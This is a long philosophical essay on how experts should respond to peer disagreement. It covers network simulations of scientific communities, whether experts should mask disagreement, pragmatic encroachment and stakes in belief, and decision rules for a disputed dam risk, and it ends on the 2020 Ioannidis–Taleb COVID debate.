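Zollman thought the ordering of the three networks would stay the same whatever the success rates. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the ring's advantage often disappeared. With ten researchers, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and was gone at 52.5%. It also shrank as groups grew and as each researcher collected more data per round. With 100 researchers and the original success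 rates, the complete network found the better option in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them. The complete network took 20 rounds on average, compared with 1,977 for the ring.

So limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, the samples are small and the options differ little. Rosenstock and colleagues add that nobody knows which real research communities are in that position. They also find it odd to respond to a shortage of data by showing people less of it. A group could instead encourage some members to keep trying both options, or agree on how much data it needs before anyone gives up on one. In other models, dense communication works better, for instance when some members are biased and try to win the rest over.

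Experiments with real people give the original idea some support. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025), a review of the field, describes several in which people linked in networks searched for the best solution to a problem. Limiting what they could see of each other's work sometimes improved the group's performance, because they tried a wider range of solutions. Zollman concludes that this variety brings little benefit on easy problems, since people are likely to find the answer on their own.

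Variety also has to end at some point. Zollman showed in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009) that a group can preserve variety either by limiting information or by starting with extreme beliefs, but that a group that does both may stay divided indefinitely. Wu and O'Connor likewise warn in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) that whatever keeps a field diverse can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

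### Believing one thing and working on another

The researchers in Zollman's model always test the option they think is better, so whenever they change their minds about that, they also change their research. But a real scientist can adopt a theory as a working hypothesis, design experiments around it and apply for money to run them while thinking it is probably false.

Dividing researchers between rival theories can make sense even when everyone agrees about the probabilities. Suppose ten researchers all give one theory a 70% chance of being right and its only rival 30%. Anyone who works on the right theory has a 20% chance of proving it, independently of the others. If all ten work on the favourite, the chance that someone finds a proof is about 62%. If seven work on the favourite and three on the rival, it rises to about 70%. The last three researchers add more by working on the rival,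 which would otherwise have nobody, than by joining the seven already working on the favourite. The group therefore benefits from having three people work on the less likely theory, even if none of them believes it.

In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues argue that many critics of conciliation have overlooked this distinction. They built a version of Zollman's model in which researchers share their opinions as well as their data. Some groups conciliated by averaging their credences after each round, while others used only the data. They separately varied how researchers chose what to test.

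When researchers always tested the option they thought better, conciliatory groups, whose members averaged their opinions, did significantly worse than steadfast ones. Averaging left every member with the same favourite, so they all tested it and learned nothing more about the other option. When researchers tested the less favoured option just 0.5% of the time, the two kinds of group did equally well. Both kinds also did better when researchers stuck with an option for ten rounds after it began to look worse, though the steadfast groups stayed ahead. When researchers waited 50 rounds, ten-member conciliatory groups found the better option 93.1% of the time, and steadfast ones 95.7%.

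An earlier simulation by Igor Douven had the opposite result. Conciliatory groups were slower but ended up closer to the truth. In his model, every researcher receives a noisy signal of the truth in each round, whatever she believes, so averaging opinions mostly cancels out errors. In Zollman's model, researchers who all believe the same thing stop receiving evidence about the alternative. Conciliation is therefore a danger to a field mainly when it stops researchers from testing alternatives.

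One objection is that belief and effort are hard to separate in practice. Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt argue that scientists who hold firm look for new evidence and notice anomalies they had glossed over. Justin and colleagues reply that these benefits come from a way of inquiring, which a scientist can adopt without being sure of her theory. This is right in principle, but people may not be motivated to spend ten years on an idea they think has a 10% chance, and the simulations don't model discouragement.

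Borge and Lo Guercio, in *Learning from Scientific Disagreement*, defend standing firm in belief itself, at least in some cases. Their example is the dispute over how much weight randomised trials deserve in medicine. A dispute about what counts as good evidence is harder to settle by averaging two numbers. But each side could keep running the kind of study it prefers while becoming less confident that the other side is wrong.

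Much of the puzzle disappears once we separate what experts believe from what they choose to investigate. Giesecke and Ferguson could each have given their governments a less confident estimate and carried on with the same research. The worried engineer could lower her estimate of 20% and still spend the next year comparing this dam with old ones, because that work might show her first estimate was right.

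### What a deadline changes

Continued disagreement benefits a group only if it has time to correct mistakes. If the groups of 100 in Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations had to act after 50 rounds, the complete network would usually have agreed by then, but the ring would usually still be divided, so its greater long-run reliability would not help. A group in this position should share all its evidence among its members.

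However, the deadline doesn't make the complete network any more reliable. The network still settles on the worse option in about nine runs in a thousand.

A deadline also changes which option is worth trying. Suppose a doctor has 100 patients and an old treatment that cures 50% of them. She thinks there is a 30% chance that a new treatment cures 60%, and a 70% chance that it cures only 45%, so she expects it to cure 49.5% on average. If these are the last patients who will ever have the disease, she should use the old treatment. If another 1,000 will follow, and trying the new treatment on the first 100 would show how good it is, she should try it. On average, that means half a cure fewer among the first 100 and 30 more among the rest. Her credence that the new treatment is better is 30% in both cases, but finding out is more useful when more patients will follow.

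Hurried groups face a further problem if people hear each other's conclusions but not their evidence. Zollman's review illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person in a line privately draws three marbles, then says aloud which colour she thinks is more common in the bag. The first person says red. You are fourth, and you have drawn two blue and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so your six marbles together are either evenly split or mostly red. The second and third people also say red, but they might have said so even if they had drawn what you did. You say red too, and so does everyone after you, so a hundred people can agree on the evidence of a few marbles.

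Economists call this an information cascade. In laboratory versions, groups largely behave as the theory predicts and waste much of the information they have. They do better when someone ignores the earlier answers and reports what her own marbles suggest, because the people after her then learn something new.

Here the group needs more communication, because it would do much better if everyone announced her marbles. An emergency panel could similarly ask each member to write down an estimate, with reasons, before anyone speaks. That takes a few minutes, so even a very short deadline rarely rules it out.

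A deadline doesn't usually end the inquiry. If a dam's owner must decide by Friday whether to lower the water, he can lower it then and raise it again in the spring. The engineers don't have to agree by Friday, as long as he knows what each of them thinks. In 2020, governments had to respond to Covid-19 within weeks, but they could change course later, so evidence that arrived after the first decisions was still useful.

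### Whether experts should speak with one voice

When the public needs an answer, experts often feel pressure to agree on one. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), by the philosopher John Beatty, describes a group of scientists who had to recommend a maximum acceptable dose of radiation. They had to balance the benefits of consensus against reporting accurately how far they disagreed, and concerns about their credibility and authority influenced how they did so. A group like this may "jointly accept" a position for its report, whatever its members think individually.

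*Masking Expert Disagreement*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes two reasons Beatty considers for experts to hide their disagreements. One is paternalistic. Experts might present a united front for the public's sake, as parents who disagree about bringing up children may do for the children's sake. The other is that experts protect their standing by not contradicting each other openly.

The comparison with parents is weak, because a town council deciding how much to spend on a dam needs to know how uncertain the danger is. The second reason has merit, since people who stopped listening to experts altogether would often be worse off. Cocchiaro and Trpin cite evidence that public disputes between scientists make people less attentive to an issue and less accepting of the science. But hiding disagreement protects experts' standing whether or not they deserve it, and if the disagreement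 later comes out, people have reason to distrust the next report too.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, had a related problem with its 2007 report, which projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of this century. That range left out future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which the authors thought they understood too poorly to estimate. They said so, and added that they could not exclude a larger rise. But anyone who remembered only the two numbers would have missed the warning, and the omitted risk was mainly that the sea would rise further.

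Oppenheimer and colleagues responded in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that policymakers also need to hear about extreme possibilities that a consensus may leave out or play down. In *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (2012), O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer used interviews and IPCC documents to study how the panel lost its earlier agreement about the West Antarctic ice sheet. They attribute the change partly to new findings and partly to how the IPCC chose its writing groups and how those groups worked together. Different IPCC authors might therefore have produced a different range from the same research.

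There is still a good case for agreed reports. Governments can't read thousands of papers and judge between them, and a statement that survives months of argument among people with different backgrounds deserves more weight than one scientist's opinion. If experts only publish separately, a handful of dissenters can look like half the field. Agreement on what is settled also shows readers how narrow the remaining dispute is.

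These are reasons for writing a joint report, but not for hiding disagreement in it. The experts can state what they all accept, give the range of their individual estimates, and explain why they differ. If nine engineers put the risk at 0.1% and one at 20%, the council should hear both figures, how many engineers hold each, and why the tenth disagrees. It should also hear whether the nine worked independently or all relied on the same calculation.

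Experts can sometimes agree on a recommendation without agreeing on the risk. Suppose lowering the reservoir would cost $1 million and remove the danger, and a failure would cost $2 billion. The expected loss from leaving the water where it is would be $2 million if the chance of failure is 0.1%, and $400 million if it is 20%. Either loss is more than the cost of lowering the water, so both of the original engineers could sign a recommendation to lower it that includes their two estimates.

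## Whether high stakes change what one should believe

Both dam engineers can recommend lowering the water, because a failure would do far more harm than the precaution. One might argue that the size of the possible loss should also affect what they believe. An error about the dam could drown a town, so anyone who forms a belief about it needs very strong grounds, and learning that an equally able colleague disagrees weakens those grounds. On this argument, when a mistake could do this much harm, an engineer in a dispute should give up her own view and adopt the consensus.

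The first two steps are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Suppose the less worried engineer has been treating it as settled that the dam will hold. If his grounds are now too weak for such a serious question, he should stop treating it as settled, but he can suspend judgement and has no new reason to believe that the dam will fail. Kelly describes how the equal weight view leads two people to agnosticism when one is confident that an accused man is guilty and the other is equally confident that he isn't.

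When two people disagree, or a profession splits evenly, there is no consensus to join. If nine out of ten engineers have independently reached the same answer about a dam, the tenth has a reason to move towards their view. That reason comes from how many people disagree with her and how they reached their opinions, so it is the same whether the dam stands above a town or an empty field.

### Knowing that the bank will be open

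The most developed defence of the first step is pragmatic encroachment, the view that the practical consequences of being wrong affect whether a belief is justified or amounts to knowledge. Its best-known examples are two cases that the philosopher Keith DeRose published in 1992. A man and his wife drive to their bank on a Friday afternoon to deposit their pay, and see long queues. He suggests coming back on Saturday. In the first case, it doesn't matter when they deposit the money. She wonders whether the bank will be open, and he says he knows it will, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In the second case, they have just written a large and important cheque, which will bounce unless the money is in the account by Monday. She reminds him of this, adds that banks do change their hours, and asks whether he knows the bank will be open on Saturday. He is as confident as before,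 but he says no and goes in to make sure.

DeRose thought the man spoke truly both times. The man had the same evidence in both cases, so DeRose concluded that the word "know" sets a more demanding standard in some conversations than in others. Stanley (2005), in *Knowledge and Practical Interests*, held that the word's meaning stays the same. On his account, the man knows in the first case but not in the second, because what someone knows depends partly on how much is at stake for that person.

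Fantl and McGrath (2002) give a similar pair of cases in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*. A stranger on a station platform in Boston tells you that the approaching train stops in Foxboro, which someone told him when he bought his ticket. His word seems good enough if you are going further down the line to see friends and would only mildly prefer an express. But if your career depends on reaching Foxboro as soon as possible, his word doesn't seem good enough, and you should check.

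Fantl and McGrath admit that such reactions can't settle the matter alone, so they offer an argument. Suppose you know that the train stops in Foxboro, and that if it does, boarding it is the best thing you can do. Then you know that boarding is best, so it must be rational to board. If it would be rash to board without checking, you can't have known that the train stops there. They extend this to justification, arguing that someone is justified in believing a claim only if it is rational for her to act as if it were true.

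The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so high stakes can take away people's right to a belief without giving them the right to a new one. A town may rationally lower the water behind its dam, as if the dam were about to fail, when everyone thinks it will probably hold. So even someone who accepts pragmatic encroachment can't argue from high stakes that people should believe what others believe.

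The view also has some odd consequences. If the bank agrees on Friday night to cover the cheque, the man outside apparently comes to know that it opens on Saturdays, although he has learned nothing about its hours. *Changes* quotes the philosopher Crispin Wright, who found it absurd that anyone could gain knowledge just because a question had become less important. Another problem concerns what people say about others' knowledge. In a case of Stewart Cohen's, Mary and John need to know whether their flight stops in Chicago. They decide that a printed itinerary isn't good enough, and add that Smith, who has read the same itinerary, doesn't know either. If Smith has less at stake, Stanley must say that their remark about him may be false. According to Fantl and McGrath's *Critical Study of John Hawthorne, Knowledge and Lotteries*, Stanley explains the remark by saying that people tend to judge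 others as if they shared their own situation.

Most people also don't react to the bank cases as Stanley supposed. *Practical Interests, Relevant Alternatives, and Knowledge Attributions* found that raising the stakes didn't move most participants from attributing knowledge to denying it, though it affected how confidently they attributed it. This removes some of the support Stanley drew from common sense, but it doesn't undermine the argument about action, which never depended on how most people react to the cases.

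### Where the bar comes from

One way to model pragmatic encroachment is to say that a person may believe something outright only if her credence reaches a threshold, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose two engineers disagree about how likely another dam is to hold for the next decade. One has a credence of 0.99 that it will, the other has 0.91, and they respond by averaging, which brings both to 0.95. If the threshold is 0.90, both could believe that the dam would hold before they compared figures, and both still can. If the threshold is 0.98, only the first could believe it before, and now neither can.

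The engineers' average credence that the dam will hold is 0.95 in both cases, regardless of the stakes. (The geometric mean of their odds gives about 0.97, which also falls between the two bars.) Raising the bar changed only what they may do with that result. It didn't bring them closer to believing outright that the dam will fail, which would require a credence of 0.98 in failure, while theirs is 0.05.

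The condition about action also suggests where the bar should be. Suppose the man outside the bank would pay $10 to avoid the queue, and coming back to a closed bank would cost him $90. Driving home is worth the risk if his credence that the bank will be open is above 0.90, because at 0.90 the expected gain and the expected loss are both $9. If a closed bank would cost him $490, his credence must be above 0.98. In general, if relying on a claim, compared with playing safe, gains b when the claim is true and loses c when it is false, the bar is c / (b + c).

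The confidence a person needs before acting depends on how large the possible loss is compared with the possible gain, not on the total at stake. If both were a thousand times larger, the person would need the same confidence. Weatherson (2024) makes this point in *Knowledge*, where he defends a version of the view that stakes affect what people know. He thinks that people lose knowledge in "long-odds" situations, where the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain, and that high stakes matter because they nearly always bring long odds with them.

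On this view, the less worried engineer's credence that the dam will hold was too low to support his belief even before anyone disagreed with him. Leaving the water alone would save $1 million if the dam holds and lose $2 billion if it fails, so he would need a credence of at least 0.9995 to rely on the dam. His was 0.999, and his colleague's 20% moves him further below the threshold.

Baumann (2024), in *What's A(t) Stake?*, says that philosophers have seldom examined the notion of stakes in detail, and distinguishes the stakes of an event from the stakes of knowing about it and the stakes of acting. The formula for the bar includes only what someone would lose by relying on a false belief. A flood would be a disaster for the town whatever anyone believed, but if nobody could lower the water or leave the valley, the formula would give no reason to raise the bar.

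### Freedman on unequal interests

Freedman (2013) makes the most direct attempt to apply these ideas to disagreement between peers, in *Interests, Disagreement and Epistemic Risk*. On her theory, a person is justified in believing a claim at a given time if and only if their evidence supports it in proportion to their interest in it. An interest is anything that makes the claim matter to the person, whether practically, because it bears on something they might do, or emotionally, because it bears on their happiness or well-being. A greater interest raises what Freedman calls the epistemic risk of accepting the claim, so the person needs more evidence.

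Freedman identifies a gap in evidentialism, the view that evidence alone determines whether a belief is justified. Most evidentialists don't require conclusive evidence, so they need to explain how much is enough. Freedman argues that nothing in the evidence can settle this. When we judge whether someone has looked into a question carefully enough, we tacitly consider how much it matters to her, and Freedman's theory makes this explicit.

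Freedman uses three cases to show what she thinks follows for peers. In the tenure case, two equally attentive colleagues attend a department meeting about revised promotion rules. Someone remarks casually that candidates now need one more journal article than before. The first listener, a full professor who came out of a sense of duty, believes the remark. The second comes up for review next year, and the change would seriously hurt her chances. She assumes that the speaker was joking or mistaken, since she would surely have heard about the change earlier, and concludes that the number is the same. As they leave, they discover that they disagree. Freedman thinks that both beliefs were justified. In her view, the professor may keep his belief, because his colleague's doubts reflect her heavier burden of evidence. The colleague should notice that he took the remark seriously, become less sure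 that it was wrong, and suspend judgement until she can investigate.

The second case adapts an example of Richard Feldman's. Your friends George and Gracie own cars of the same model and colour. One such car pulls up outside your house, and you can't see the driver. Feldman concluded that you should suspend judgement about who has arrived, however much it matters to you. In Freedman's version, you and your spouse also hear a man's voice at the door, which is some evidence that it is George. You don't mind who it is, but your spouse finds George intolerable. Freedman holds that you may believe George has come, while your spouse should suspend judgement until she has looked out of the window. Nothing she plans to do depends on the answer, so her stake is entirely emotional. If her bad mood would also spoil your day, she needs still more evidence, but only to the extent that she is aware of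 your feelings and cares about them. Freedman concedes that emotional stakes are more controversial than practical ones and says that her argument would work without them.

In the third case, two people watch a dance recital. One thinks a certain girl is among the weakest in the class, while the girl's parent thinks she is the best. The other spectator can discount the parent's opinion because parents are known to overrate their children, a reason that doesn't depend on this performance. Freedman uses the case to separate her theory from wishful thinking. The parent wants the girl to be good and so settles for less evidence. But the girl hopes to become a dancer, so the parent has a strong interest in her real ability and, by Freedman's standard, needs better evidence than a stranger does, whether the parent's opinion of her is high or low. If both had thought the girl weak, the stranger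 could have believed it after one performance, while the parent should have suspended judgement and asked her teacher and some other parents.

Freedman concludes that peers should give each other's views equal weight only when they have roughly equal interests in the question. When their interests differ, the one with less at stake may be entitled to keep their view, even though the other has the same evidence and is just as able.

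The tenure case doesn't fit her own theory very well. If the junior colleague needs stronger evidence to believe the requirement has gone up, she should also need stronger evidence to believe it hasn't. Being wrong about that would be at least as bad for her, since she might arrive at her review one article short. So she should have suspended judgement from the beginning. Perhaps her thought that she would have heard about such a change was good evidence against it. But then the two colleagues may not have had the same evidence, which would explain their disagreement without reference to their interests.

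A more general difficulty is that Freedman's peers may agree about the probabilities. You and your spouse could both be 85% sure that George is at the door. You count that as enough for belief and she doesn't, but neither of you has any reason to dispute the other's figure. In *A Quick Thought About the Phenomenon of Reasonable Religious Disagreement*, the blogger exapologist tentatively suggested something close to Freedman's result for disputes about religion, and a commenter raised this objection. He wrote that the standard for being tall may differ between a basketball court and a school dance, but 73 inches is the same height in both. Similarly, the standard for knowledge may vary with the stakes without changing how persuasive the evidence is. Freedman may have found a limit to what equal weight implies about outright belief. But the two engineers differ over the probability itself,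 and she gives no reason why they should combine 20% and 0.1% any differently because one of them cares more.

Her theory would also make it easier for people to hold settled beliefs about dangers that don't threaten them. Suppose an engineer who lives below the dam and a consultant who lives abroad are both 97% sure that it will hold. The consultant, but not the engineer, might be entitled to believe outright that it will. A council that heard only their outright beliefs could think that the experts disagreed and that the consultant was more reassuring, even though both had made the same estimate.

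### When everyone has the same stake

In all of Freedman's cases, one person has more to lose than the other, but one can infer what her view implies when a danger threatens both equally. Suppose both dam engineers live in the valley with their families and care equally about the outcome. Neither can stand firm by claiming to have less at stake, so they should give each other's opinions equal weight. They also face the same demanding standard for outright belief. If their combined estimate doesn't meet it, both should suspend judgement.

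This part of Freedman's theory comes closest to supporting the argument from stakes to consensus, but it falls well short. Equal weight is appropriate here because the engineers' interests are equal, and they would be just as equal if the engineers were arguing over a $45 share of a restaurant bill. The size of the stakes affects only how much evidence they need afterwards, and it makes the belief that the dam is safe as hard to justify as the belief that it isn't. exapologist similarly concludes that peers with the same stakes should each move at least a little towards the other. Neither account implies that one side should move further because the danger is greater.

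People in equal danger may not have equal interests in Freedman's sense, because she measures interest by how much something matters to the person. One neighbour may lie awake thinking about the dam while another, whose house stands just as low, hardly considers it. By her standard, the first needs more evidence than the second. Stanley, in his account of knowledge, also counts stakes that people don't know they have. For him, what a family stood to lose could keep it from knowing that the valley was safe, even if it had no idea it was living below a dam.

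### What evidentialists say

Evidentialists reject the theory at its first step. Feldman's position is that stakes aren't evidence. That the town would drown doesn't make it more likely, or less, that the concrete will crack, so it can't change how strongly the file supports either conclusion. His opponents agree with him about this much. Freedman says that interests don't count in favour of a claim's truth, and Fantl and McGrath say that having a lot at stake isn't in itself evidence, except in rare cases where someone has special background information. (An engineer might know, for instance, that inspectors examine dams above towns more thoroughly. For her, the presence of a town would be some evidence that the dam is sound.)

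Feldman adds that a person can always suspend judgement, even when she can't avoid acting. So the importance of a question never forces anyone to take a side on it. As he told the University of Rochester, "It's OK not to have an opinion." *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* points out that two people can rationally resolve a dispute by both suspending judgement, as well as by one of them accepting the other's view. According to the abstract of Feldman's *Evidentialism, higher-order evidence, and disagreement* (2009), disagreement between peers is no reason to abandon evidentialism, and there is no true general principle about how to respond to it beyond following the evidence.

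Freedman replies that this advice is hollow, since evidence can't determine when a person has enough of it. Her challenge is fair, but she doesn't fully meet it either. Fantl and McGrath considered a similar argument by David Owens and observed that it isn't enough to say that needs and interests are relevant. One also needs a rule for how much evidence a given interest requires. The formula c / (b + c) is such a rule for practical stakes. Freedman asks for evidence "in proportion" to a person's interest, but it is hard to say how much an intense dislike of George would require.

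Evidentialists also need to explain why it seems wrong for the man outside the bank to rely on his memory when the cheque might bounce. Richard Foley's explanation, as Fantl and McGrath report it, is that we confuse epistemically rational belief with responsible belief. An epistemically rational belief serves the single goal of having accurate and comprehensive beliefs now. Whether a belief is responsible also depends on a person's other goals and her limited time, so responsible belief requires more care on important questions. The man's belief is equally rational whether the stakes are low or high, but leaving it unchecked is less responsible when they are high. According to *Evidentialism and Pragmatic Constraints on Outright Belief*, someone who believes a claim outright must at least be confident enough to be willing to act on it in her circumstances. A man who insists on going in to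 check may therefore no longer believe outright that the bank will be open, in which case the stakes have affected whether he has the belief, not how well his evidence supports it.

### Bosses and bears

In *Banks, Bosses, and Bears*, Leary (2021) offers an explanation that gives the stakes a larger role. She accepts that someone who might lose her home if the bank is closed has a good reason not to believe it will be open. But she thinks the reason is practical, like the reason a parent has not to believe that their son committed a violent crime when believing it would make them suffer. On her view, this kind of reason doesn't make the belief that the bank will be open any less justified.

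Leary argues that other attitudes can be risky in the same way as belief. Adima has plenty of evidence that her boss, Bob, is an admirable man. She stays late at work to impress people she admires, and there is a small chance that Bob is secretly a sexual harasser. If she admires him, acts on it and is wrong about him, she could be seriously harmed. That may be a reason not to admire him, but it isn't evidence that he is any less admirable. In another case, a biologist is very confident that the bear in front of her belongs to a harmless species, but it might be a young one from a similar species that attacks people who show no fear. She would be safer if she were afraid, but this doesn't show that the bear is dangerous. The bank case has the same structure, since the harm comes only if the customer believes that the bank will be open, acts on the belief and is wrong. Leary concludes that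 we should treat belief like admiration and fear.

A defender of pragmatic encroachment can answer that belief differs from admiration because people reason from it. Someone who believes that the bank will be open makes no plans for finding it closed, and whether that is too risky depends on what would happen if she were wrong. Leary discusses a version of this reply by James Fritz, who adds that people find it natural to withhold belief when they think about a foreclosure but very hard to do so in exchange for a bribe. Leary answers that banks do sometimes change their hours, which gives the customer an ordinary reason for doubt whatever the stakes, and that thinking about the foreclosure makes the customer pay more attention to this reason. This plausibly explains why doubt comes so easily in such cases, but it less clearly answers the point about planning, which does seem to distinguish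 belief from admiration.

Whether Leary or her opponents are right doesn't make much difference to two people who disagree. Both sides agree that the customer shouldn't rely on the bank being open, and neither gives her a reason to believe it will be closed. If Leary is right, high stakes may make it unwise for an engineer to be certain about the dam, but they don't affect how well the file supports the engineer's estimate.

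### Stakes as a reason to look again

High stakes also affect belief less directly, by giving people a reason to find out more. If a third expert would charge $50,000 to review the file, it would be absurd to hire him for a garden pond, but foolish not to hire him for a dam that could destroy $2 billion worth of property. In a small example from Elgin, Fred is sure that a word is spelled "ignomineous", and George, who spells just as well, is sure that it is "ignominious". They should probably both suspend judgement and consult a dictionary, which takes a minute. The engineers can't look up the answer, but they can get more evidence by drilling another core.

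High stakes can be a reason to investigate without being a reason to expect a particular result. Suppose the worried engineer has revised her estimate to 10% after talking to her colleague and is waiting for the results of a new core sample. She thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the results will raise her estimate to 28% and a two-in-three chance that they will lower it to 1%. Weighted by their probabilities, those two estimates average 10%, as they must if she is reasoning consistently. The size of the disaster explains why she ordered the test, but it doesn't justify changing her estimate before the results arrive.

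She may still have a reason to stop treating the question as settled while she waits. Leary takes an example from Mark Schroeder, in which a doctor has removed a suspicious spot from your skin and the results are due tomorrow. All your earlier biopsies were clear, but it seems premature to believe today that this one will be too. The seriousness of cancer isn't the whole explanation, as Leary shows with the example of an order of paper towels that you don't urgently need. The shop has always delivered on the promised day, and it will soon send an email confirming the date. Leary thinks the coming email is still some reason to wait before believing that the towels will arrive on the promised day, because a belief formed now is more likely to be wrong than one formed later. So high stakes can lead people to order tests, and the pending results can then be a reason to suspend judgement that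 doesn't depend on the stakes.

A person's stake in a question can also be evidence of how well she has judged it. If an engineer assessing a dam will lose her licence over a mistake, she may have checked her work more carefully. Suppose she is wrong 5% of the time on a yes-or-no question about the dam, a colleague who skimmed the file is wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, she will be right about 83% of the time. The independence principle allows her colleague to use this evidence, because it doesn't depend on the reasoning in dispute.

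A stake that makes someone more careful can also make them less reliable. An engineer who certified a dam last year has a strong motive to recheck it thoroughly, but an equally strong wish to have been right the first time. Her colleague can't tell from this alone whether to trust her more or less. He would learn more by asking what she did, such as whether she recalculated the figures from the raw readings or only reread her old report. If both live below the dam and care equally about it, their stakes don't show which of them has been more careful, so they have to compare their work.

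## Whether high stakes change what one should do

Both dam engineers could recommend lowering the water when that would cost $1 million and a failure would cost $2 billion. Suppose instead that lowering it would cost $3 million and a failure would cost $100 million, because the valley contains only farms. The worried engineer, who puts the chance of failure at 20%, expects a loss of $20 million if the owner does nothing, so she would still recommend lowering the water. Her colleague, who puts the chance at 0.1%, expects a loss of $100,000, so he wouldn't.

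Combining the experts' estimates doesn't settle the owner's decision either, because the result depends on how he combines them. The arithmetic mean of the estimates is about 10%, which makes the expected loss $10 million, more than three times the cost of lowering the water. The geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 1.6% and an expected loss of $1.6 million, roughly half the cost.

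If there were a town in the valley, a failure would cost $4 billion. With the colleague's estimate of a 0.1% chance of failure, the expected loss would be $4 million, and even he should want to lower the water. In general, a precaution that removes a danger is worth buying if the chance of the loss is greater than the precaution's price divided by the size of the loss. For a precaution that costs $3 million, this gives the following results.

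| Cost of a failure | Who would lower the water |
|---|---|
| Below $15 million | Neither engineer |
| $15 million to $30 million | The worried engineer, but nobody who uses either pooled figure |
| $30 million to about $190 million | The worried engineer, and anyone who uses the arithmetic mean |
| About $190 million to $3 billion | Everyone except her colleague |
| Above $3 billion | Everyone |

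High stakes can thus lead people to agree on what to do when neither has changed their mind about the facts. (Upco, the rule that multiplies the engineers' odds, is an exception. It gives 0.025%, so even with the town in the valley the expected loss would be only $1 million, and the owner would do nothing although both engineers would act.)

### Costly precautions and tiny probabilities

The engineers agree about the town because the precaution is cheap compared with the loss. If lowering the water cut off a city's supply, at a cost of $300 million, it would be worth doing only if the chance of failure were above 7.5%. That threshold lies between the pooled estimates of 1.6% and 10%, so the owner again has to choose between pooling rules.

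Precautions can also be dangerous. Suppose the colleague thinks there is a 2% chance that lowering the water quickly would cause a landslide as deadly as the flood. By his figures, the precaution is twenty times as dangerous as leaving the water alone. Reminding him how many people live in the town won't persuade him, because he is worried about the same people.

Multiplying probabilities by losses also gives strange results when the probability is tiny and the loss enormous. A stranger might tell the owner that there is one chance in a billion that the dam will set off a series of disasters costing $4 quadrillion, several times all the wealth in the world. The expected loss is $4 million, so by the same calculation the owner should pay $3 million to prevent the disasters, and then pay the next stranger who tells a similar story.

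Philosophers call this kind of case Pascal's mugging, and they have no agreed answer to it. One difficulty is that the owner can't tell from experience whether the chance is one in a billion or one in ten billion, and at one in ten billion he shouldn't pay. Ignoring every risk below one in a million could also be a mistake. If he faced 100,000 separate risks of one in two million, he would ignore them all, although the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 5%. The colleague's 0.1% is much larger than these risks, and engineers can compare a yearly risk of that size with the history of other dams, even if they argue about which dams to count.

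### Deciding without a single estimate

The owner could also keep the two estimates separate, for example by working out the expected loss from each option on each expert's figures, then choosing the option whose highest expected loss is smallest. In the valley with farms, lowering the water costs $3 million whoever is right. Leaving it has an expected loss of $100,000 on the colleague's figures and $20 million on the worried engineer's, so the owner lowers it.

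This worst-case rule gives no weight to the colleague's figure. A milder version gives some weight to the worst result and the rest to the best. The owner would then lower the water if he gave the worried engineer's figure a weight of at least 15%. Someone who can't decide between the pooling rules may find it easier to decide whether her figure deserves that much weight.

The main objection to both versions is that one extreme opinion can decide the outcome. If nine careful engineers put the risk at 0.1% and a tenth engineer puts it at 90%, the worst-case rule requires the owner to act on the 90% figure. The owner needs some way to decide whose estimates to consider, and the rule doesn't provide one.

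The philosopher Brian Hill has proposed that the more a decision matters, the more confidence a person should require in the probability judgements she relies on. Vaguer judgements are easier to be confident in, so on his account she has to consider a wider set of probabilities as the stakes rise. She can then apply a cautious rule, such as the worst-case one, to that set.

Suppose the owner has heard from several engineers. He thinks the risk is between 1% and 2%, but without much confidence. He is fairly confident that it is between 0.5% and 5%, and very confident that it is between 0.1% and 20%. For a small dam with the same risk, where a $3,000 repair would prevent a $100,000 loss, he might use the narrowest range. The worst expected loss would be $2,000, so he wouldn't pay for the repair. For the large dam, where spending $3 million would prevent a $100 million loss, he might use the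 middle range. The worst expected loss would then be $5 million, so he would pay.

The price is 3% of the loss in both cases, so an owner who used a single probability would treat them alike. Hill's proposal makes the absolute size of the stakes matter too. It gives the owner a reason to take more account of dissenters when more is at stake, but no reason to move towards the majority. He can disregard an engineer's outlying estimate in a minor decision but may have to include it in a major one, even though his beliefs about the dam are the same in both.

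One objection is that the result depends on how people divide up their decisions. A thousand owners of small dams would each refuse the $3,000 repair, but a company that owned all thousand dams would be making a $3 million decision and might buy every repair. A defender could reply that the company is in a different position, because if it underestimates the risk, it does so for all thousand dams at once. The proposal is also less helpful when the precaution itself has uncertain dangers. Considering a wider range of probabilities then makes both options look worse and may not show which is better.

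### The dispute over early COVID-19 policy

John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who studies extreme risks and wrote *The Black Swan*, had a dispute of this kind in 2020. On 17 March, Ioannidis published an article complaining that governments were making enormous decisions about the new coronavirus without reliable data. Nobody knew how many people had caught it or how well the proposed restrictions would work. Taleb thought this ignorance was a reason to act at once. That June, the International Institute of Forecasters arranged for the two to debate in writing.

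In his article, Ioannidis calculated that about 10,000 Americans would die if the virus infected 1% of them and killed 0.3% of those infected. Science-Based Medicine, a website critical of him, later quoted this calculation. He also described a much worse scenario, with 40 million deaths worldwide, but he thought that long lockdowns might be worse still. In the article's closing lines, which MedicalBrief reproduced, he wrote that they could eventually put "billions, not just millions, of lives" at stake. He compared lockdowns to jumping off a cliff, and wanted some evidence about where people would land.

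In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) accused Ioannidis of the "delay fallacy", the idea that we should wait to decide because we will know more later. Ioannidis said that this misrepresented him. An epidemic grows while people wait, so it is easiest to stop at the beginning, when they know least about it. Taleb and colleagues argued that uncertainty often strengthens the case for caution, just as a passenger who isn't sure that the pilot can fly should get off the plane while it is still on the ground.

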